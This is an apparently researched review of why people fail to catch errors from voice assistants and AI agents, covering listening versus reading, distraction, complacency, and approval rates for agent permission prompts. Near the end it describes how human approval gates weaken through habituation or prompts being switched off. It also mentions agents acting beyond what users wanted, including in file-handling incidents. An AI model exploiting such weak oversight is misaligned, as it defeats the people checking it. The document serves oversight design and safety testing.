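*Social presence* is the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being. People who have it may apply the habits of human conversation, including the assumption that a speaker is trying to tell the truth. Anderl and colleagues measured social presence on a seven-point scale. In their first experiment it averaged 3.4 for the voice, 3.7 for typed chat and 2.5 for the encyclopaedia, and people who felt it more strongly found the answers more credible. This fits the idea that conversation makes people less wary, but the researchers didn't manipulate social presence, so something else may cause both the feeling and the belief. Chat also scored slightly higher than the voice on social presence in both experiments, but people didn't find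 its answers more credible. Social presence therefore can't explain why they found the voice more credible than chat in the first experiment.

In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, spoken replies made the chatbot seem both more human and more accurate. Having the chatbot call itself "I" instead of "the system" did not make it seem more human, and changed the accuracy ratings only for some topics. A voice may be a much stronger sign of a person than a pronoun is.

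Geipel and Keysar favour habit as the explanation. Children pick up speech without lessons, and people use it mostly for informal talk. Reading takes years of instruction, and people associate it with school, work and official documents. Speech may therefore encourage a quick, intuitive answer, and print a more careful one. If so, listening should reduce accuracy only where the intuitive answer is wrong, which is roughly what they found. In Chicago, listeners got 87% of the ordinary questions right and readers 88%, but listeners did worse on the riddles.

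However, those ordinary questions were easy. If hearing a question puts a slight extra burden on memory or attention, the effect might not show when nearly everyone answers correctly. The experiments also didn't measure anyone's habits. The explanation fits the results, but other explanations might also fit.

The fourth possible explanation, *fluency*, has the most evidence against it. Fluency is the ease with which a person takes something in. People tend to believe statements they can process easily, so a voice would have an advantage if listening were easier than reading. But in both of Anderl and colleagues' experiments, people found the voice harder to follow than either kind of text. Since easier answers also seemed more credible, fluency should have made the voice less convincing. Geipel and colleagues also found little support for fluency. Greater ease should have made the task more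 enjoyable for listeners and the new technologies more familiar, but listeners enjoyed the task less than readers did, and the technologies didn't seem more familiar to them.

Listeners may also pay less attention than readers. In the third risk experiment, they reported feeling less involved. Geipel and colleagues suggest that less attentive people may give less weight to drawbacks because drawbacks take more effort to process than advantages. But listeners were not consistently worse at recognising what the descriptions had mentioned. Anderl and colleagues also found no difference in the mental effort people reported, though people may not notice if their attention wanders while they listen.

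Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they imply different things for a driver. Hearing the name again should help her if the problem is that speech is gone once spoken, but if the problem is a habit of taking speech casually, she could hear "Martin Klein" three times and still treat it as casual talk.

### When listening makes people suspicious

Listening doesn't always make people less critical. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* (Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater, 2024) found that people who heard in a conversation that information was missing were more suspicious than people who saw this on a screen.

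In the first of three experiments, 1,811 people imagined choosing a restaurant in Los Angeles. Some saw a page from the review site Yelp, some heard a recorded phone call to the restaurant, and some got both. In some versions, the restaurant's hygiene grade was missing. The page showed either a dash or a note that the owner had not reported the grade, while on the phone the host said there wasn't one or refused to share it. A missing grade put people off much more when they heard about it on the phone, and they were more likely to remember afterwards that it was missing. People were even less willing to eat there if the host paused before refusing.

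A second experiment, with 905 people, replaced the host with Google Assistant, which said that the owner had decided not to give the grade. People who heard this were again more suspicious than those who saw the Yelp page. People who read the same exchange as a chat were also more suspicious, but less so than the listeners. In the third experiment, 801 people considered hiring a dog walker who had not enabled customer references. Listeners were less willing to hire him than people who read the notice on a screen, even though the wording was identical.

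At first sight this contradicts Gaiser and Utz, whose listeners didn't mind when an answer came without a source. The difference may be that Gurney and colleagues' speakers drew attention to the gap. In a conversation, people tend to wonder why someone has said a thing in a particular way, and "I'm not prepared to share that" gives them plenty to wonder about. An answer that merely leaves out its source gives them nothing. (People in the restaurant and dog-walker experiments could also go back to the recording or page while they made their main judgement.)

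Listeners may therefore be good at noticing signs of evasion but poor at noticing a wrong fact. The driver's assistant gave her no such sign. It said "I've found the contact for the invoice, Martin Klein" as confidently as it would have said "Marta". If it had added that it was unsure of the first name, she might well have been more alert to the mistake, just as listeners in González and colleagues' study were better at judging answers when the assistant stated its confidence.

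### Doubts about the evidence

The effects are mostly small. In both of Gaiser and Utz's experiments, hearing an answer instead of reading it raised its credibility by about a quarter of a standard deviation overall, so the average listener would find an answer more credible than about 60% of readers would. An effect this size could matter across millions of answers, but it is little help in predicting whether a particular driver will believe a particular sentence.

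Other research has found no advantage for voices. Gaiser and Utz cite a study of messaging apps by Sundar and colleagues, in which video made false stories more believable but audio did no better than text. They also mention studies of online news in which people responded more favourably to text. Ischen and colleagues, in research presented in 2021, reported that people did less mental processing with a text-based assistant than with a voice-based one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that listeners just make less effort.

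There are also objections to the way the experiments worked:

- **People did not ask their own questions.** In most of these experiments they overheard or read a prepared exchange. Anderl and colleagues expect the effect of conversation to be stronger in real use, because social presence should grow as people get to know an assistant. But a person who asks a question for a reason may also listen more critically to the answer.
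- **Caring about the topic may not protect people.** Gaiser and Utz expected errors to cost more credibility among people who felt involved in a topic. They found the opposite, possibly because involved people thought they knew the answer already and only skimmed it.
- **The voices were limited.** Gaiser and Utz used a single Alexa voice, and people may have brought their experience of Alexa with them.

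The third objection matters less than it might seem. Geipel and Keysar used recordings of several human speakers, and listeners missed more whichever speaker they heard. A synthetic voice that sounds fully human is therefore unlikely to remove the problem, and could make it worse if social presence is part of the cause.

One experiment with ChatGPT gives some reason to doubt that people believe spoken answers more readily. Tessitore et al. had people use ChatGPT by text or by speech for story-based tasks that required careful reasoning. Those who used speech then reported more trust in technological systems in general, but they did not find ChatGPT more truthful or have fewer doubts about its accuracy. The difference in general trust may be due to chance. The questionnaire had nine items, and if speech affected none of them and the answers were independent, at least one would still show a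 difference this strong about 16% of the time. The experiment measured trust, not whether people could tell good answers from bad ones, so it doesn't contradict the evidence from trick questions.

Almost everyone in these experiments had nothing to do but listen. Gaiser and Utz think that people would be even less critical at home, where they often do something else while talking to a smart speaker. That is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it.

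The comparison with reading is also only partly relevant to a driver, who can't safely read the request anyway. It is mainly useful to designers. If they test a confirmation question on a phone screen and people catch 53% of the errors, they can't assume that people will catch as many when they hear the same question.

These experiments are also more informative about claims than about requests. To judge "Shall I pay Martin Klein?", the driver doesn't have to decide whether to trust the assistant, because she knows whom she wants to pay. But the assistant first told her that Martin was the contact for the invoice. If she believes that, she may notice the unexpected first name, which should have stopped her, but conclude that she had misremembered it and approve the payment.

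## Belief and agreement when attention is short

A driver also has to watch traffic, and some psychologists think that being busy is enough to make people believe statements they would otherwise have rejected, even when they have heard and understood them. If so, the driver could hear "Martin Klein" clearly and still accept him as the payee, because she was watching a cyclist when she would otherwise have objected.

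### Believing first and doubting afterwards

Most people would say, as Descartes did, that they can understand an idea before deciding whether to believe it. Spinoza thought that people believe whatever they understand and can reject it only afterwards. In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) turned Spinoza's idea into a theory that experiments could test.

1. To understand a statement is to take it as true, at least briefly.
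2. Rejecting it is a separate step, in which the person marks it as false.
3. That step takes time and mental capacity.
4. A second task can interrupt it.
5. A distracted person will therefore go on believing some false statements, but won't start doubting true ones.

Gilbert and his co-authors compare the mind to a library that tags every novel and leaves factual books untagged. This saves work, but a new novel that nobody has read yet has no tag, so it looks like a factual book. In Descartes's library, novels and factual books both get tags, so the librarian can see that an untagged book still needs reading.

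The fifth point separates the two theories. If people normally wait before deciding, an interruption should leave them equally unsure about true and false statements.

### Interrupted definitions and smiles

In the first experiment, 35 women at the University of Texas read made-up definitions of words they thought were Hopi, such as "A twyrin is a doctor". After most definitions, the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen. Sometimes a tone sounded three quarters of a second later, and the student had to press a button as fast as she could. In the second experiment, 20 women watched videos of smiling men and learned whether each man was really happy or faking it. The interruption was a tone that they had to identify as high or low. Both groups later tried to remember what had been true and what false.

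| Items remembered correctly | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| False definitions | 55% | 35% |
| True definitions | 55% | 58% |
| Fake smiles | 65% | 35% |
| Real smiles | 60% | 65% |

The interruptions harmed memory only for the false items, as the theory predicts. The results were the same whether the women learned that a smile was fake before or after they saw it. Gilbert and colleagues took this as a sign that a warning doesn't let people start from disbelief.

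These well-known results are based on very few answers. Each woman had only two interrupted false items, so the two 35% figures come from roughly 70 answers in one experiment and 36 in the other.

The smiles also allow another interpretation. After an interruption, the women called 65% of the real smiles real, but they also called 65% of the fake smiles real. That is a d′ of zero. They may have believed every smile and failed to correct some of those beliefs, but they may equally have forgotten what they had learned and guessed "real" about two times in three. With the definitions, d′ fell less, from about 0.9 to 0.6. (This is a rough figure, because the women could also answer that they had never seen a definition or had never learned whether it was true.)

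Gilbert and colleagues considered whether the women were guessing "true" when in doubt. Those who wrongly called an interrupted definition true took no longer over it than over other mistakes of this kind, so they didn't seem to be hesitating. When the test included definitions they had never seen, the women called 8% of them false and only 3% true, though guessing should have led them to call more of them true than false.

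The third experiment involved no interruptions. Students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark and then judged statements about it, some of which they had speed-read about ten seconds earlier without judging them. They correctly rejected 75.5% of the false statements they had speed-read, compared with 83.1% of those they hadn't seen before. But they also accepted more of the true statements they had speed-read, 95.9% compared with 91.6%. Reading a statement without judging it therefore made students more willing to believe it, but no worse at telling true from false, as measured by d′ (about 2.4 for speed-read statements and 2.3 for new ones).

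The driver likewise hears the claim about Martin Klein a few seconds before the request that depends on it. If she doesn't examine the claim, the request may sound a little more right than it would have on its own.

### False evidence in a crime report

Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, studied the decisions people make after reading something false. Participants acted as trial judges and read two crime reports, with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false statements made one crime look worse and the other milder. Half the participants also had to watch a line of moving digits and press a button at every 5.

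All the participants had been told that red meant false. The essay *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?* reports that undistracted people recommended an average prison sentence of 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime look worse and 6.03 years when they made it look milder. Distracted people recommended 5.83 years for the milder version and nearly twice as long for the worse one.

*The Power of the Truth Bias* (Pantazi, Kissine and Klein, 2018) repeated this with speech. In Brussels, 74 students heard the two reports read by a man and a woman, one of whom gave only true information and the other only false. Half also counted how often they heard a form of the French verb *avoir* ("to have"). The false statements influenced both groups, and counting made no reliable difference to their influence. The gap between the two perpetrators' ratings was 0.48 standard deviations for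 those who counted and 0.57 for those who just listened. Counting made people's memory worse for true and new statements as well as false ones.

A second version, in which 43 students read the reports from a moving line of text, gave the same result. The distracted students got only about 18% of the digit trials right, so they may have largely ignored the digits, and the distraction may not have worked as intended.

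Pantazi and colleagues conclude that people probably go wrong after they have understood a statement, when they remember what it said but forget that it was false. A driver could therefore be misled by a false claim even in a parked car, and driving would also make her more forgetful in general.

The way information is presented also affects whether people believe it. When Pantazi and colleagues presented the statements one at a time instead of as part of a story, the bias towards believing false ones shrank and was no longer reliable overall. An assistant's reply that runs a claim and two actions together smoothly is closer to the story format.

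### Guessing when unsure

A person who doesn't know whether something is true, but has to say either "true" or "false", has to guess. Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, found that people in this position tend to guess "true". The tendency disappeared when they were allowed to say they were undecided.

In *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, Street and Kingstone (2016) showed 82 students silent eight-second clips of people talking, each followed by the word "Truth" or "Lie". For some clips, they distracted the students with a tone that required a key press. Later, one group judged whether each speaker had told the truth or lied. They answered "truth" for 47% of the clips without a tone and 56% of those with one. The other group could also answer "unsure". With those answers excluded, this group answered "truth" 48% of the time without a tone and 51% with one, a difference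 that could easily be due to chance.

On this view, distraction leaves people unsure whether a statement is true rather than making them believe it, and they guess from what is usual in the situation. Most people tell the truth most of the time, so "true" is a good guess. Police officers, who expect suspects to lie, tend to guess "false". Experiments that separate memory from guessing have found that distraction can make people forget that a statement was true, which Gilbert's theory doesn't predict.

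People expect to answer "Shall I go ahead?" with yes or no. If the assistant has been right 98 times out of 100, a driver who only half heard the request has good reason to guess that it is right again. Under Gilbert's theory, a third option such as "I'm not sure" would help her little, because she already believes what she heard. If Street and Kingstone are right, that option would replace some mistaken approvals with a pause.

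Even then, the "unsure" option might not help much. Only about 10% of answers in the group that had it were "unsure", and a driver who is certain she heard "Marta" has no reason to choose it.

### What the listener already knows

The students could not check from memory whether a twyrin is a doctor, so they had only the word on the screen to go by. The driver can check from memory because she knows whom she owes money.

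Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, therefore repeated the definitions experiment with statements about the real world. They showed 36 students 96 statements, each followed by the word "true" or "false". On half the trials, the students also had to respond to a tone. Some statements were about things people have firm beliefs about ("Soft soap is edible"), and others were about things they don't ("Toothpaste contains sulfur"). For false statements without firm beliefs, the tone lowered correct answers from 55% to 45%. For false statements with firm beliefs, it lowered them only from 83% to 79%. The smaller drop narrowly missed statistical significance, so knowledge seems to protect people a good deal, though perhaps not completely.

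Richter and colleagues also found signs that people can reject a false statement without trying to. In another experiment, people only had to judge whether a word was spelled correctly. They had more trouble answering "yes" when the word completed a false sentence, although the truth of the sentence was irrelevant to the task. This is hard to explain if disbelief always takes a deliberate second step.

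It also helps to have a replacement for the false statement. The Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false?* gives the example "Amy is liberal". People who learn that this is false tend to remember that Amy is conservative, a point Hasson, Simmons and Todorov made in 2005. The driver can replace Martin with Marta. But if she doubts an assistant's claim that a garage closes at six, she still doesn't know when it closes.

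What people know helps them least in catching errors that are consistent with it. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, ran the definitions experiment with plausible and implausible statements about the real world. When the statements were plausible, people mistook false ones for true more often than true ones for false, and the pattern reversed when the statements were implausible. A voice assistant's mistakes will often be plausible, such as confusing one name in the driver's contacts with another or choosing the wrong day of the week. She would be more likely to notice an implausible mistake, such as a payment of 48,000 euros.

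Porot and Mandelbaum still defend Gilbert's theory in *Belief*, arguing that people accept information automatically, and that the mental process for rejecting it takes attention and can't operate under load. They allow that people in a sceptical frame of mind seem able to reject things quickly. The review *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way in the Battle With Disinformation* goes further and argues that people have effective ways of rejecting falsehoods spontaneously. Distrust seems to bring the alternative to mind. In one experiment that Richter and colleagues describe, people shown a face they had learned to distrust responded faster to a word when it followed its opposite ("full" after "hollow") than when it followed a word of similar meaning.

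Richter's students took the test after the distractions were over, so a defender of Gilbert could argue that they could have used their knowledge then. Richter and colleagues tried to rule this out by setting deadlines for the answers, and found that firm beliefs still helped. But in all these memory experiments, people were distracted while learning and not while answering, whereas the driver has to answer while she is still distracted.

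Approving a request also differs slightly from believing a statement, because a question like "Shall I pay Martin Klein?" is neither true nor false. But to say yes sensibly, the driver has to accept the unspoken claim that this is what she asked for. She can judge that well if the correct name is fresh in her mind. If she only half remembers an amount, she is closer to the students who had to decide about toothpaste.

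### Good reasons and poor ones

Psychologists have long known that distraction can make people easier to persuade. Gilbert and colleagues cite this finding in support of their theory, but it has another explanation: a distracted listener has less chance to think of objections.

Petty, Wells and Brock tested that explanation in 1976 by varying how strong the arguments were. Distraction increased agreement with weak arguments and reduced agreement with strong ones. If it simply made people believe what they heard, it should have increased agreement with both. Distraction apparently blocks the thoughts listeners would otherwise have had, and it reduces agreement with strong arguments because those thoughts would mostly have been favourable.

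So the quality of an assistant's reasons may make less difference to a busy user. Suppose the driver's assistant adds, "I chose Martin because you've emailed him before." With time to think, she would see that this is a poor reason to pay him. In traffic, it may persuade her nearly as well as a good reason, such as "because his name is on the invoice". She may also reject a sound suggestion, such as leaving a motorway early because of an accident ahead, since she doesn't take in the reason for it.

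Distraction lowers d′ by bringing the two rejection rates closer together. If, for illustration, she rejects 70% of badly supported requests and 10% of well-supported ones when parked, her d′ is 1.8. If she rejects 50% and 20% in traffic, it is about 0.8. González and colleagues' listeners judged answers more accurately when the assistant added a sentence of evidence, but they were sitting at a computer with nothing else to do.

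Research on news headlines has found a similar effect. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) had people judge headlines quickly while keeping a pattern in mind, and then judge them again with no time limit and nothing to remember. The second time, people believed fewer of the false headlines but about as many of the true ones, so they had become better at telling true from false, not just more suspicious. Because the time limit and the memory task were imposed together, the experiment can't show which of them impaired people's judgment.

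### Listening and a second task together

Listening can make people worse at catching errors, and so can doing a second task. Measuring the combined effect would require four conditions, in which people read or hear the same statements, with or without a second task. None of the experiments described here tested the detection of false statements this way.

Pantazi and colleagues tested listeners and readers in separate experiments with different distracting tasks. Distraction slightly reduced the influence of false statements on listeners and slightly increased it on readers, from 1.00 to 1.35 standard deviations. Neither change was reliable, and the experiments differed in too many other ways for a useful comparison. The combined effect of distraction and listening therefore has to be inferred.

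In Geipel and Keysar's experiment, readers caught 53% of the trick questions and listeners caught 43%. The table shows three possibilities for listeners if a second task lowers the readers' rate by 20 points, as the tone did for false definitions. Everything in the table's last two columns is invented.

| How the effects combine | Reading only | Listening only | Reading with a second task | Listening with a second task |
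|---|---|---|---|---|
| They add up | 53% | 43% | 33% | 23% |
| They overlap | 53% | 43% | 33% | 33% |
| They amplify each other | 53% | 43% | 33% | 10% |

The effects of voice and divided attention would add up if they had separate causes. For example, hearing a statement aloud might make a driver take it more casually, while traffic makes her forget part of it.

The effects of divided attention and voice would overlap if both worked by preventing careful thought. In that case, a driver already kept from thinking carefully by traffic would be no worse off hearing a request than reading it, even ignoring the danger of looking away from the road to read.

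Amplification is most likely when a request is long, because the listener has to rely on memory, which driving disrupts. This should affect the 14-second request much more than "Pay Martin Klein?", which a driver can judge almost as soon as she hears it.

The other task a person is doing also matters. If multiple resource theory is right, a driver in traffic could find a short spoken request easier to check than a written one, while a cook listening to the radio might find the written one easier.

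An experimenter who tested all four conditions could still mistake one pattern for another. If listeners catch few errors to begin with, that number can't drop much, so a second task may seem to do them little extra harm.

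## Complacency: how reliable assistants come to be approved unchecked

*Complacency* means checking an automated system less than is warranted because it has usually been right. If the driver's assistant has paid her last forty invoices correctly, she has good reason to expect it to pay the right Klein on the forty-first. She also has no warning that some of what she hears will be false, unlike the participants in most experiments on belief and distraction.

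How much checking is warranted depends on the stakes as well as the system's record. A check is worth making when

p × q × L > c

Here p is the chance that a request is wrong, q is the chance that a check would catch the error, L is the loss if the error goes through, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose 2% of payment requests are wrong, a check catches half the errors, and money sent to the wrong person never comes back. Checking a 480-euro payment then saves 4.80 euros on average, which is well worth two seconds of attention. Checking a request to play a song saves next to nothing. If the assistant improves until only 0.2% of payments are wrong, checking the same payment saves 48 cents on average. That may still be worthwhile in a parked car, but at a busy junction c includes some risk of a crash, and the driver would do better to answer later.

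A user who approves a voice assistant's choice of song without checking it is justified in trusting it, because a wrong song does little harm. She is complacent if she gives a payment no more thought than the song. In both cases she says "yes" and nearly always gets what she wanted, so the difference between justified trust and complacency is rarely noticed.

The driver could also approve the wrong payee because she notices the wrong name but assumes that the assistant is right. This is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a system's advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. A complacent driver, by contrast, doesn't notice the error because she doesn't compare the names.

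*Habituation* is a weakening response to a repeated signal. It can happen to people whether or not they trust the assistant. People click away cookie notices on websites they distrust, and a driver who hears "Shall I go ahead?" ten times a day may start answering without considering what the assistant is asking. Researchers who only count missed errors can't distinguish habituation from trust in the assistant.

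### Watching gauges while flying

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiments on complacency. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They kept a target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks, while software monitored gauges and corrected most of the faults. They also had to catch the faults that the software missed.

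An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), details what appears to be the first of these experiments, with 24 people. Some worked with software that caught faults at a constant rate, either 14 of every 16 or 9 of every 16. For the others, the software switched between those rates every ten minutes. When the software missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had drifted.

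Both groups did about equally well in the first ten minutes. From then on, the people with variable software caught significantly more of its misses. Their detection rate passed 80% after 40 minutes, while the rate for people with constant software stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off. The people who had used constant software then improved but still didn't catch up.

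Oddly, it made no significant difference whether the constant software caught 88% of faults or 56%. If people relax because a system is accurate, those with the better software should have missed more. The variable software caught 72% on average, which lies between the two constant rates, yet its users did better than both constant groups. The researchers' explanation is that people who meet a device behaving in the same way every time form an early idea of it and stop revising it. On this account, predictability matters more than accuracy, at least within the range they tested. (The constant group was small, so splitting it in two could easily have hidden a real difference.)

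An assistant that makes the same few mistakes month after month resembles the constant software but is far more accurate. Parasuraman and colleagues thought complacency could do harm even with software more than 99% reliable, if it then failed completely, but they didn't test this.

Parasuraman and colleagues report that when watching the gauges was people's only task, they caught the software's misses very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the software's reliability varied. In their review of many more studies, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. A driver talking to an assistant is always in that position, but someone giving the same orders from a sofa may not be.

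The instructions alone probably don't explain the effect. The researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, but they also said that the software was imperfect and that catching its failures was their job. The people with variable software had the same instructions and caught many more faults, apparently without tracking the target any worse. So the others probably had attention to spare and didn't use it.

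A confirmation gate has an advantage over a gauge because the driver knows to check when the assistant asks. A false claim such as "Done, I've paid it" is more like the green light.

### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people oversee an AI agent that writes computer code. They gave 36 programmers six short tasks each. In two, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a fault that made an automatic test fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two, it had a hidden fault that passed the test. The instructions explained that the test covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and edit the result before handing it over.

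In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

The programmers fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden faults that yielded a usable result. After 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were hardly more confident when they had fixed the fault. In the first half of the experiment, their average rating was 4.30 after a fix and 4.12 after a miss.

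They spent 10.8 minutes on average on the tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on the tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must be a result of finding the fault, because somebody who finds one then has to repair it and test the repair. The difference therefore doesn't show that five more minutes of scrutiny would have caught the faults they missed.

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far each check got.

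| Stage | Cases that reached it (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required automatic test | 65 |
| Checked a specific risk in the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two faults in less targeted ways, one of them by reading the code.) By far the largest drop is between the first two rows. Nearly everybody checked something, but many only reran an old example or asked the agent to check its own work. The driver could make the same mistake by listening carefully for the amount and the day, finding them correct, and approving the payment to Martin in the belief that she had checked it properly.

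Some of these misses probably reflected a lack of skill rather than complacency. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. The share of participants who fixed the fault also varied by task, from 8% on one to 75% on another.

The order of the tasks gives better evidence of complacency. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. A single success may have been enough to make them relax again.

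The second figure comes from only six people, and one more success would have doubled it, so this striking result may not hold up. The researchers also compared all the hidden faults that came before a visible failure in the same half of the experiment with all those that came after, and found almost no difference (39% and 40%). That comparison is also imperfect, because by the second half everyone had already met a visible failure in the first. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence for a short-lived effect suggestive.

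Halfway through, the researchers showed participants the results of their first three tasks, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to check than before, but more of their checks exposed the fault and they understood the evidence better. Practice may explain part of the improvement. The driver has to wait much longer for feedback, perhaps until Marta writes to ask where her money is.

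### What changes for a listener

The programmers had the code on a screen and nothing else to do. A driver has neither advantage, but she wouldn't necessarily catch fewer than 39% of wrong requests, because her task is easier in some ways. She needs no training to know whom she owes money, and she doesn't have to invent a test to find the error because the assistant says the wrong name aloud.

The programmers who caught a hidden fault spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, and some of those pauses were probably for reading and thinking. A driver can't take several more minutes to think, because she has only a few seconds to answer the assistant and may need them to get through a roundabout.

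She also meets errors much less often. If 2% of requests are wrong and the errors are independent, 98% of the errors will come straight after a correct request. Half the runs of correct requests between errors will last at least 34 requests. If a failure makes people more careful only until the next success, the effect will have worn off before almost every error the driver meets. An earlier failure can make her more careful only if she noticed it.

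Her sense of how well she is checking may not help much either. Dissanayake and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its output without much thought. Some said they had done so deliberately because the task didn't matter. One said that when really busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." The programmers' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative than their confidence. The 16 people who caught one hidden fault and missed the other rated their checking, on average, almost a point higher out of 5 for the fault they caught. So people may have some idea of how much effort they put in, even when they misjudge whether it was enough.

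### A car assistant that reports its progress

An assistant could keep the driver involved by telling her what it is doing as it works. *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at BMW and two German universities, compared such an assistant with one that worked in silence. The 45 participants, recruited from a car company, sat in a mock-up of a car. In half the tasks, they also kept a simulated car in its lane by clicking a mouse.

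In one task, much like the invoice, the participant asked the assistant to drive to a Mr Bergheim, find his address in an email and add a charging stop if the battery would run low. One version of the assistant reported its progress every five seconds, in speech and on a display, first announcing that it had found Lukas Bergheim in the contacts. The other version stayed silent for 33 seconds and then summarised everything. Both finished after 45 seconds.

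People preferred the version with progress reports. They rated it about 1.2 points faster on a seven-point scale, although it took the same time, and trusted it about 0.3 points more. They also rated their workload about four points lower on a 100-point scale, though ratings of mental demand didn't change significantly. Most of the drop was in frustration, so the reports seem to have made waiting less annoying.

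Kirmayr and colleagues collected only ratings and interviews, and did not measure whether people caught errors. The assistant's replies were scripted, and participants read their requests from a screen. Trust rose even though both versions of the assistant did the same things equally well.

Progress reports might still help with oversight. A driver who hears "I have found Lukas Bergheim in your contacts" by itself has only one detail to check and several seconds to check it, which suits a listener much better than a long summary. But the reports might also make her feel well informed while she checks nothing, like the programmers who reran an example and felt confident. An experiment in which the assistant sometimes picks the wrong Bergheim could settle this.

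In the interviews, participants said they wanted plenty of detail at first and less once the assistant had proved reliable. "With more trust, it can say less," one of them said. Another wanted it to remember past answers and ask fewer questions. Most made an exception for tasks where a mistake would be costly, and one gave the example of contacts. (These were predictions after about an hour in the laboratory, so the participants may feel differently after months of real use.)

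It is reasonable for participants to want less detail as errors become rarer, because each check is then less valuable, but they need that detail to catch the errors that remain. If the assistant now says only "Paying the invoice", the driver can't notice that it heard "Martin", however carefully she listens. Participants also expected the assistant to ask whenever a request was ambiguous, but it won't ask if it is sure it heard "Martin".

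### How often people approve an agent's requests

The best figures on everyday approvals come from programmers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In manual mode, the agent asks permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives the figure as 97%.

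These figures leave out people who have stopped answering prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run some commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts turned off. A driver who tells her assistant to always pay invoices without asking would also be left out of such figures.

Anthropic argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users approve by reflex. It might, but the rate alone can't establish that. If p is again the share of requests that are wrong, q the detection rate and f the false refusal rate, then

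approval rate = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − q)

Suppose 30 of every 1,000 requests are wrong. Three very different reviewers would all approve 97% of them.

| Reviewer | Wrong requests rejected | Right requests rejected | Approval rate | Errors let through (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks perfectly | 100% | 0% | 97% | 0 |
| Catches half | 50% | 1.5% | 97% | 15 |
| Refuses at random | 3% | 3% | 97% | 29 |

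If we know how many requests are wrong, the approval rate sets an upper limit on the share of errors a reviewer could have caught. If 100 of the 1,000 requests were wrong, a reviewer who rejected only 30 could have caught at most 30% of the errors. When the assistant is very accurate, the limit doesn't help us judge reviewers, because even a perfect one would approve nearly everything.

OpenAI's automated reviewer combined a high approval rate with good detection in tests. It approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had also approved, and rejected 90.3% of invented requests in which an agent went further than its user wanted (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

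When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Anthropic suggests that they may read plans more carefully than commands. But plans are also easier to improve on, so users may reject one because they have thought of something better.

People also approve requests that they can't judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, a user who approves a routine-looking instruction to run a setup script also allows whatever code the script contains. Even a careful user can't judge much from such a prompt. A driver would have the same problem if a voice assistant asked, "Shall I go ahead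 with the usual?"

Even a long record of approvals doesn't show why people gave them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. So an assistant could misread the driver if it took forty quick approvals as a sign that she wanted fewer questions.

### Growing trust or fading attention

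If people approve more of an agent's work over time, they may be getting careless, or the work may be getting better. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish between these explanations by following 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from people's earliest reviews to their latest, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

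Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation for the rise in approvals of the agents' code, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. Reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general, since approvals of human-written code fell over the same months in the same projects. The agents weren't submitting smaller changes either.

Better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to comment on, and this weakens that argument. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality, and they acknowledge that the extra approvals would be rational if the agents had improved. Reviewers are also far from approving everything, since they still approve only 37% of what they see.

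Experimenters can get around this problem by planting errors, so that they know which requests are wrong. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing people who approve agents' actions at work in this way, using wrong but harmless proposals that the system blocks even if somebody approves them. It points out that if approvals are a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than it is under company policy.

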